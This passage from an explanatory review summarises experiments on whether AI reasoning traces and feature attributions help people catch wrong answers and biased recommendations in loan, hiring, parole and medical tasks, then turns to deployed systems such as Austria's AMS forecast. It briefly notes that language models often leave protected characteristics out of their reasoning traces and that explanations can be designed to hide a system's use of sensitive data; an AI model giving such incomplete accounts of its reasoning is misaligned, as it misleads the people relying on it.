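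They argue that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" for a single decision, because the user can check the highlighted path through the maze whether or not the AI used it to find its way. They accept that a faithful explanation may help developers find faults in a model. Faithfulness also matters to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

Lending is one of the tasks in their table where explanations failed. If a loan officer learns that an applicant lost 30 points for a short time in her job, he can check her employment dates but not whether she would repay the loan, because repayment is in the future and the explanation doesn't settle it. Most decisions that explanation laws cover have this problem.

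### Reasoning traces on law school questions

Readers might be able to check more with a reasoning trace than with a feature attribution, since they can examine each step. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people, who each answered ten LSAT-style questions with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the reasoning with the answers. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right five times out of ten, and they didn't tell participants which answers were wrong.

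| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

All three groups did better than the AI alone. People who saw full traces did worst, but they thought they had done as well as the others. Summaries made people trust the AI more without improving their scores.

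This experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in the full-trace group came from the traces, because that group's setup also differed in other ways. The other two groups used GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't release its full traces, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. Both models scored five out of ten on the chosen questions, but they may have written in different styles or made mistakes that were easier or harder to spot. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's answer, which Fernandes and colleagues expected to help by giving people a chance to think for themselves first.

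The comparison between summaries and bare answers doesn't have this problem, because both groups used GPT-5. It is also closer to what most users of commercial chatbots see today. The difference of 0.07 questions between these groups is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the summaries probably had little effect on accuracy.

None of the formats helped people recognize their own mistakes. Participants rated their confidence after every question. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the chance that they were more confident in the right one was about 59% with bare answers, 56% with full traces and 59% with summaries, compared with 50% for guessing.

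Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot help explain the low scores. About 35% of the full-trace group mostly took the chatbot's answers or followed its suggestions. Only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning, which people would have to do to catch a mistake. In the summary group, 28% relied on the chatbot for answers and 29% made the comparison.

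### Answers people couldn't work out themselves

Some of the LSAT participants could have solved the questions without help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who would have to rely mostly on the explanation. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

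| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

A fifth group saw arguments for and against each answer, an arrangement meant to improve checking, and accepted 46.9% of the wrong ones.

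In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw full traces accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so they became somewhat better at telling the two apart. This result is more favorable than the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

The study's own measure points the same way. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Because each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the rates in the table give:

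- **Full trace:** 54.0 ÷ (54.0 + 75.0) = 41.9%
- **Answer only:** 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%

False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. If so, the trace gave participants who saw it something useful.

The study is too small to be conclusive. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the 6.6-point difference in correct judgments between full traces and bare answers has a standard error of about 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The apparent advantage of seeing both sides may also be due to chance.

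Participants rated 56.5% of the traces as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Some people may have taken a muddled trace as a sign that the answer was wrong. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

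R1 dates from early 2025, and the strongest current models would probably get far more of these problems right. Their users would see wrong answers much less often than the participants did, and might be less prepared for them.

### When users know something the AI doesn't

A loan officer sometimes has information that the AI lacks, such as an applicant's explanation, given over the phone, for a gap in her employment. He can then correct the AI without finding a fault in its reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers.

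Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers used a formula that gave personality fit the most weight to determine who was a good hire. In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI could see the personality score. In the next 20, the participants could see it, and the researchers told them that the AI couldn't. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

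When participants had the extra information, those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The increase was less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions, but it was very unlikely to be due to chance. It occurred even though participants had already made up their own minds and knew that the AI was missing the most important score.

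Agreeing with the AI more often is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, so Chen and colleagues also measured how much the extra information improved people's final decisions. Accuracy rose by 18.2% for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2% for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0% for those who saw extensive reasoning. They conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge.

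That is a reasonable interpretation, but the figures may exaggerate the harm. They compare the second 20 rounds with the first 20. In the first 20, the AI was better at the task than the participants, and those who saw its reasoning did slightly better than the others because they agreed with it more, so they had less room to improve. All three groups also made good use of the personality score and agreed with the AI less often once they had it. Seeing the reasoning reduced this adjustment but did not prevent it.

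### Finding a planted error

The experiments so far mostly measured whether people accepted an answer, but Lim and colleagues asked people to find the mistake in a piece of reasoning. They got the best result of any study here. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them solutions to math, logic and factual problems in six formats, all written by GPT-5. The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and left the others correct. Participants had to pick the faulty step, report no error, or say they couldn't tell.

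| Format | Chosen as favorite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan followed by its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

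With plain traces, people located nearly every error and rarely objected to a correct step. If they had simply been suspicious of everything, they would have raised many false alarms, and if they had guessed, they would often have picked the wrong step, since a typical solution had about four. People can therefore use written reasoning to find a mistake, at least when the reasoning is short and they know to look for one.

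Most participants preferred to see a plan before its execution, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in this format, far fewer than in the plain traces. The study was small, with at most 50 judgments per format. The percentages imply that people found 21 of 22 errors in the plain traces and probably 12 of 21 in the plans, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in false alarms, probably 2 against 5 in 26 correct solutions, could easily be due to chance.

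The task was also about as easy as checking can be. Each faulty solution contained exactly one error, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants could see the problem and had only a few steps to read. A chatbot user may face a far longer trace without knowing how many errors it contains, if any, and may have no particular reason to look for them.

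Some errors are hard to find even in short reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behavior in that situation was acceptable. The reasoning was sound in some cases and had a planted flaw in others. The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

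| Planted flaw | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People caught most contradictions and invented details but fewer than half of the omissions. Since 15.5% reported an error where there was none, some of those who flagged an omission were probably just suspicious. Park and colleagues point out that readers can find a contradiction in the text but can notice an omission only by thinking of what should be there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they weren't really wrong to accept the reasoning.

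Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models. Like people, AI checkers were worse at catching omissions than contradictions, detecting between 30% and 68% of the planted omissions but at least 70% of the contradictions.

People who missed a flaw trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who reported an error rated it 1.99. Readers therefore lower their trust when they notice a problem, but they have difficulty noticing it. They may also overlook an unstated factor, such as religion in the loan example, because it too is missing from the text.

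### Why shown reasoning persuades people

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results. One is fluency, in which people mistake the ease of reading clear, well-organized text for understanding it. Fernandes and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Both kinds of trace made the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable to use, and participants who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. But the link between enjoyment and overestimation is only a correlation, and people who think they did well may remember the chatbot more fondly as a result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an earlier, consistent finding that longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

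Fluency doesn't explain everything, because raw traces often aren't fluent. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning on five-point scales. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 scored about 3.5 for how well people understood them, while summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5. People also rated the raw traces as far more mentally demanding (4.65) than the summaries (2.87).

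These ratings support a second explanation, that people may reasonably decide checking isn't worth the effort. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, research on this idea shows that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. The maze is the clearest example, since following a path takes seconds. The short traces in the study by Lim and colleagues also fit, as does the note about unusual apartments, which meant people didn't have to spot them on their own.

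Fernandes and colleagues think their results count against this explanation. They take it to predict that a long, demanding trace will make people rely on the AI less, yet the full-trace group overestimated the AI's performance the most. But the explanation could also mean that a long trace shouldn't help, because people have little reason to check a trace if that takes more work than answering the question. One participant complained that the responses were "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time. The full-trace group also reported about the same workload as the people who saw only answers, which would make sense if many in the full-trace group skimmed the traces.

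A third possibility is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The hiring experiment supports this, because brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement by almost the same amount. In the LSAT study, summaries and full traces also raised trust about equally. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations with no real content affected how much people trusted a system.

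Park and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people trust an AI more by comparing three versions of its reasoning. One used phrases such as "without doubt", one used "might" or "perhaps", and one was neutral. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, but average trust was 2.70 for both the confident and neutral versions. The confident wording seems to have made people less critical without making them think more highly of the AI, which suggests that competence isn't all that matters. Asking users how much they trust a system may therefore not reveal that they have stopped checking it.

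People may also check reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. In the same study, participants who agreed with the AI's moral judgment trusted it more and reported fewer errors. Finding an error could itself make someone disagree, so the direction of the effect is unclear. An explanation may be most useful when it shows people where they and the AI disagree. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes research in which explanations that made such differences visible helped people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate. If a loan officer has already decided to refuse an applicant, a reasoning trace that also ends in refusal gives him little reason to check it closely.

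## Experiments on noticing discrimination

Discrimination usually shows only in a comparison between groups, unlike a wrong sum, which a reader can find in a single piece of reasoning. Researchers have tested whether people notice discrimination by giving participants advice from a system that favors one group and showing some of them an explanation. They measure whether participants call the system unfair, overrule it in the right cases, and treat the groups more equally in their own decisions, any one of which people can do without the others.

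### One loan model that used gender and one that used colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the loan example in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an online lending site, and assigned each borrower a gender so that women appeared to have repaid on time less often than men. They trained one model on data that included gender, and it discriminated directly. For another model, they replaced gender with the borrower's college. Some of the colleges admitted only women, so this model discriminated through a proxy.

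The 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged 20 applicants in two sets of ten. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The women's rate was therefore 0.67 times the men's, well under four-fifths. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a feature attribution drawn as a bar chart. Nobody mentioned fairness before the end of the first set.

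The table gives the effect of adding the chart in that first set. Goyal and colleagues counted a prediction of on-time repayment as an approval.

| Measure | Gender model | College model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as fair, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
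| Men approved | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Participants recognized that the model was unfair when the chart had a bar labeled "gender", but not when the bar was labeled with a college's name. In both cases, the chart led them to approve fewer women. Each set included five women, so a drop of 13 points means that every three participants together approved about two fewer women.

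Strangely, people called a model unfair and then followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped them rationalize the predictions. The written comments partly support this, at least for the college model. Participants who saw the chart sometimes judged the colleges in line with it, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". With the gender model, many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and they tended to approve the women concerned or choose "neutral". Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" as agreement with the model, so someone who refused to endorse a prediction against a woman could still count as having rejected her, which may explain part of the drop.

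The charts also raised participants' measured accuracy, by about 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the college model. But the researchers had arranged the data so that women repaid less often, and approving fewer women would therefore tend to raise measured accuracy. A bank that judged its officers against biased records could likewise reward them for following a biased model.

### Telling people about the bias

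Before the second set, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men and explained the four-fifths rule. Some of those with the college model also saw which colleges had mostly women. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip codes and race as the example.

Hearing about the bias didn't significantly change the fairness ratings or decisions of people without a chart. Those who also learned about the colleges rated the model 0.42 points less fair, but their approvals didn't change significantly.

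The information helped more when people had a chart. With the college model, the ratio of women's approvals to men's rose by 0.10 among people told only about the bias and by 0.16 among those also told about the colleges. Women's approval rates rose by 7 and 10 points respectively, while men's stayed about the same. This makes sense because participants could learn from the approval rates that the model was biased, from the list which colleges to look for, and from the chart how much the college had affected the applicant they were judging. One participant without the list thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

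With the gender model, people who had a chart approved 8 percentage points more women after hearing about the bias. The ratio rose by 0.09, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

These are among the best results for disclosure in any experiment on discrimination. But people who received the chart, the approval rates and the list of colleges had a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who received none of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The approval rates and list of colleges seem mostly to have undone the harm caused by the chart. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend charts and disclosures for helping people notice bias, but not for making decisions fairer.

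The second set also followed both practice and disclosure, and every group had been told about the bias before it. Explaining the four-fifths rule halfway through the study may have led participants to guess what the researchers hoped to see. But participants' decisions were consistently more equal than the model's own, whatever they had been shown, so having a person involved helped somewhat even when the explanation didn't.

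Some people accepted the bias after learning about it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". This participant had no evidence for that, though it could be true of a rule that does predict repayment.

### Showing a measure of bias with each recommendation

Another approach is to show users how biased the system is every time it gives advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart that showed how biased the AI was and against whom. The paper reports that people treated Black and white prisoners, and men and women, much more equally with the chart than when they decided alone.

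The result probably comes from the way they measured fairness. They calculated each person's accuracy for each group and took the difference, ignoring its direction. But each person made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce larger differences by chance. Someone who judges four Black and four white prisoners and gets three right in one group and two in the other can have a gap of 25 percentage points without being biased.

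Participants were correct about 60% of the time in every condition. We can use the binomial distribution to calculate the average gap for someone who is correct 60% of the time for both groups.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

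The reported gaps are no larger than unbiased people would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't matter, but their averages suggest otherwise. The recommendations also weren't biased, because the researchers balanced them across groups and generated the charts at random. So the study can't show whether people would correct a system that discriminated.

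When asked about the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. They found the tool harder to use with the chart, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 when they saw the recommendation alone.

### Suspecting bias and detecting errors

An explanation can make people suspicious of a system without helping them find its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge whether each of 14 short online biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Recruitment software makes similar guesses when it searches for people to tell about a job. An AI labeled the same biographies and got eight right. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes: it labeled three female professors as teachers and three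 male teachers as professors.

The researchers built two models. One used words related to the work, such as "research" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". They chose biographies for which both models gave the same answers, so everyone received identical recommendations. One group saw the work-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation.

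People who saw gendered words rated the AI 2.54 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 3.53 among those who saw work-related words. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, they also overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they weren't significantly more accurate. They were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for people who saw work-related words and 59.5% for those who saw no explanation. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

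A reader can suspect the system as a whole without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. A highlighted "she" doesn't help identify them, because the word appears in the biographies of women the AI labeled correctly as well as those it mislabeled. Suppose a suspicious reader overrides one extra recommendation in ten, regardless of whether it is right. On average she corrects 0.6 of the six wrong recommendations and reverses 0.8 of the eight right ones, so her score falls slightly. To do better, she needs a clue that distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones, such as a mention of the doctoral students a woman supervises.

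The participants behaved much like this reader. Those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair overrode 31%. As fairness ratings fell among people who saw gendered words, useful and harmful overrides both increased, at about the same rate.

Even so, their decisions became more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often with women and more often with men. This may be worthwhile, since a woman professor would be less likely to miss a suitable job advertisement. But an employer that looked only at the smaller gap could wrongly conclude that its staff had learned to spot the AI's errors.

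Highlighting work-related words had the opposite effect. People trusted the AI more and the gaps between men and women widened, although the AI's recommendations were the same, including all six stereotyped mistakes. This result parallels the example of the refusal letter that names a respectable proxy. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the effect by designing explanations that hide its system's use of sensitive information.

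They also caution that a gendered word does not prove unfairness. In earlier research they cite, including a protected characteristic in a model sometimes left disadvantaged groups better off. People were more willing to accept a model using sensitive information once they learned that removing it could harm those groups.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Most of these participants were laypeople, and experts might do better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians diagnosed real patients' cases of respiratory failure, sometimes with help from an AI model. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray behind the model's prediction. Jabbour told The Hospitalist,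 a medical news outlet, that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but that nobody had established whether they did.

An ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working alone. A deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points without explanations and about 9 with them. The explanations may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

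"Bias" in this study means a systematic error, which is not always social discrimination. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, which could become age discrimination if it led to worse treatment for them. Another model's diagnoses were affected by blurring in the X-rays, but people with blurred X-rays are not a social group. The study is therefore better evidence about whether experts notice a model relying on irrelevant information than about whether they notice prejudice.

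The age example still involves something like a proxy. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting showed that the model was using low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had to infer from marks on the bones that the model was affected by age, much as Goyal's participants had to infer gender from a college's name. The asthma rule in the older pneumonia model was easier to spot because it was written in words. Clinicians might have caught more errors if someone had told them that the model diagnosed pneumonia more often in patients over 80.

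### Following biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to biased advice given without an explanation. They asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). When they worked without AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

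People followed the advice less than 90% of the time in the experiment's other conditions. When two candidates seem equally good, following a recommendation is as sensible as any other way to choose, and no single choice looks discriminatory. But thousands of such choices, all biased in the same direction, exclude many people from one group. In the same study, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. This suggests that prompting people to think about race helped somewhat, even though the test included no information about the AI.

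In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) added counterfactual explanations to a similar task. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates, each with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then another 20 alone. In the middle phase, 14 pairs were a man and a woman, and the assistant always recommended the woman to some participants and the man to others. Half of the participants also received an explanation, such as that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if their education score had been higher.

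These explanations were false, because the assistant chose by gender in those 14 pairs and a higher score would have changed nothing. It would have recommended the other candidate if that candidate's gender had been different. Participants couldn't learn this from any one explanation, but the pattern across pairs was strong evidence. A system that ignored gender and was equally likely to pick either candidate would recommend candidates of the same gender in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 times.

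Only eight of the 294 people whose answers Kuhl and Bush analyzed reported any systematic bias. Fifty-one tried to work out how the assistant chose, and some guessed that it gave extra weight to education or preferred whoever appeared on the left. The true number who noticed bias may be higher, because the researchers asked only an optional question about whether people had noticed anything, and about a third gave no observation. Hardly anyone seems to have kept a tally, though a careful recruiter who did would have found the bias within a few minutes.

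The four groups followed the assistant's advice between 63% and 75% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to this rate. But when participants chose alone again in the last phase, those who had seen no explanations now leaned toward the gender the assistant had favored, while those who had seen explanations leaned away from it.

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked resistance, perhaps because people half sensed the bias. If so, the explanations led people to swap one preference for another rather than judge candidates fairly. The evidence is also limited, because only 130 participants, fewer than half of the sample, had seen equally qualified pairs both before and after using the assistant, and Kuhl and Bush had predicted that people would move toward the bias. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on bidding for rental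 housing, a 2023 study by Xinru Wang and colleagues, in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after they could no longer see the model's advice. It is too early to say which lasting effect is more common.

### Which people notice

People's experience and attitudes affect what they notice. In *Is This System Biased?* (2021), Jussupow and colleagues showed 339 people one of three systems that predicted whether borrowers would repay. One gave no explanations, one gave explanations that revealed a gender bias, and one gave explanations without bias. People who were at least moderately aware of gender stereotypes in society considered the biased system untrustworthy. People with little awareness of them trusted it because it seemed more transparent than the system without explanations.

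In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar describe experiments they led on whether people notice bias in training data. The 769 participants saw examples of the photographs used to train a system that recognized facial expressions. In some versions, most of the happy faces were white and most of the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants said they noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the bias, mainly when Black people appeared in the unhappy photographs.

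This disclosure showed people the skew directly rather than through a proxy. But to notice it, they had to compare the race of the faces across two categories, in pictures that were most obviously about emotion. A sentence giving the share of Black faces in each category might have worked better, as stating the approval rates did in the loan experiment.

People aren't always more alert to bias against their own group. Goyal and colleagues found no significant link between participants' gender and how they rated or used a model biased against women. General trust in AI mattered more. Participants who began the study with more trust were less likely to recognize the bias that worked through colleges, and they made less equal decisions with both models before anyone told them about the bias. This might be a problem for employers, since the staff most willing to use an AI system may also be the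 least likely to notice that it discriminates.

### What participants could see

The studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but they can be sorted by what participants saw. In the table, "visible" means that participants could see the relevant trait somewhere, whether or not the explanation named it.

| Study | Who judged | What they saw | Trait visible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
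| Goyal and colleagues, gender model | Laypeople | Chart that named gender | Yes | Recognized unfairness but approved fewer women |
| Goyal and colleagues, college model | Laypeople | Chart that named colleges | No | Missed the bias and approved fewer women |
| The same, after disclosure | Laypeople | Chart, approval rates and list of colleges | Through the list | Recognized unfairness and approved more women than before |
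| Schoeffer and colleagues | Laypeople | Highlighted words | Yes | More overrides with gendered words, no gain in accuracy |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Highlighted X-rays | Depended on the model | Large loss of accuracy, with little help from explanations |
| Wilson and colleagues | Laypeople | Recommendations only | Yes, from the résumés | Often followed the bias |
| Kuhl and Bush | Laypeople | Recommendations, some with false reasons | Yes, in photographs | Hardly anyone reported the bias |

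Seeing the protected characteristic was not enough for participants to notice discrimination. Gender was visible in every photograph Kuhl and Bush used, but participants judged one pair at a time and compared the candidates' scores, not the assistant's past choices. People became suspicious more reliably when an explanation named the protected characteristic as a reason for the output. Users of real systems may seldom see such an explanation, because the law discourages companies from using protected characteristics openly and language models often leave them out of their reasoning traces.

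Comparisons were more useful to people. Goyal and colleagues had to calculate the approval rates and describe the colleges before their participants could correct for the proxy, and even then participants improved only modestly. They also cite a 2019 study by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues, which found that explanations showing the outcomes of similar cases helped people see when a system had treated those cases differently.

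In the loan, hiring, parole and medical experiments, participants acted as decision-makers. They judged between 6 and 60 cases, often including people from both groups, and many still missed the bias. None of these experiments studied people who receive a single decision about themselves.

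## Deployed systems with open rules and unequal outcomes

We have to look at systems in real use to learn what happens to people who receive a single decision about themselves. Four such systems are well documented publicly: Austria's forecast of job seekers' prospects, a kidney-function formula that American hospitals used, the UK's score for allocating donor livers, and Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Outsiders could read at least part of each system's rules, and each system treated some groups worse than others.

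### Austria's forecast of job seekers' chances

In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) described a model their research firm built for Austria's public employment service, the AMS. It forecast each unemployed person's chance of finding work. People with at least a 66% chance of 90 days' employment within seven months went into a high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' employment within two years went into a low group, and everyone else went into a middle one.

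The group mattered because the AMS wanted to spend its money where it expected the most success. In a guide to explaining the system to job seekers, the AMS wrote that outside counsellors would look after people with low chances, so that its own advisers would have more time for the middle group.

Holl and colleagues printed the coefficients of an example, so anyone who read German and knew some statistics could see how the model treated women. The short-term forecast starts at 0.10 for a man under 30 who belongs to the reference group on every other measure. It then changes by a fixed amount for each trait that differs from that baseline.

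| Trait | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Woman with care duties | a further −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |

A total score of s corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). This gives the man a 52.5% chance, and a woman with the same record a 49.0% chance, or 45.3% if she has care duties. The model counted care duties only for women, so looking after his children did not lower a father's score.

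Austrian newspapers reported these deductions within weeks. The formula used sex directly, so anyone could read off its effect without collecting and comparing forecasts for men and women.

The printed example was fairly simple, but the digital rights group epicenter.works published a description of a fuller version with 12 variables and 371 terms. In that version, the effect of being a woman depends on age, occupation, education and nationality, among other things, so it can't be given as a single number. To find out how sex changed one woman's forecast, a reader would have to add up every term that involves sex, or run the model twice. When a campaigner from the group asked for the source code, the AMS (2019) replied with a list of the open-source programs its contractor used, such as the database software PostgreSQL.

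The agency defended the model as a description of the labour market. Johannes Kopf, a member of its management board, argued that women had lower chances of finding work and that the AMS hadn't caused this by measuring it. In a letter that epicenter.works published, the AMS added that it already used the same traits to define target groups for its programmes. It also said that employment history had the most influence on the forecast and that the agency had published all the criteria.

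A lower forecast could also help a woman. A man with a 67% chance would be in the high group, but the deduction of 0.14 would give a woman with the same record a chance of about 64% and put her in the middle group, where the AMS planned to offer more support. A woman near the boundary between the middle and low groups, however, could lose support if her sex lowered her long-term forecast too. Whether the deduction would have hurt women overall depends on how many were near each boundary.

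An accurate forecast also wouldn't show that the agency was dividing its support sensibly, because someone with poor prospects may benefit more from a training course than someone who would have found a job anyway. Austria's chamber of labour and trade union federation commissioned *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether the three groups were a suitable basis for choosing who gets which measures. The social affairs ministry (BMASGK) had promised in a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, that a research institute would observe the system's introduction and report regularly.

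The system never reached nationwide use. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the AMS planned to introduce it across Austria at the start of 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it in August 2020. The authority thought the system lacked a sufficient legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back.

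The dispute was about how much the advisers would rely on the forecast. In its training slides, the AMS (2020) called the forecast a "second opinion" and told advisers that, with a few exceptions, the decision was theirs. The authority had objected that some advisers might still decide on the forecast alone. Eurofound reports that the Federal Administrative Court sided with the agency again in 2025, because advisers kept full authority and could use other information to override the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* notes that the AMS had already had to delete all the data by then, and that the project is over.

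These rulings concern data protection. None of them settled the central dispute about the model, which is whether an employment service may lower a woman's score because she is a woman.

### The race multiplier in a kidney formula

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, because measuring it directly is slow and expensive. They enter the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, into a short statistical formula that uses no machine learning. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means weaker kidneys.

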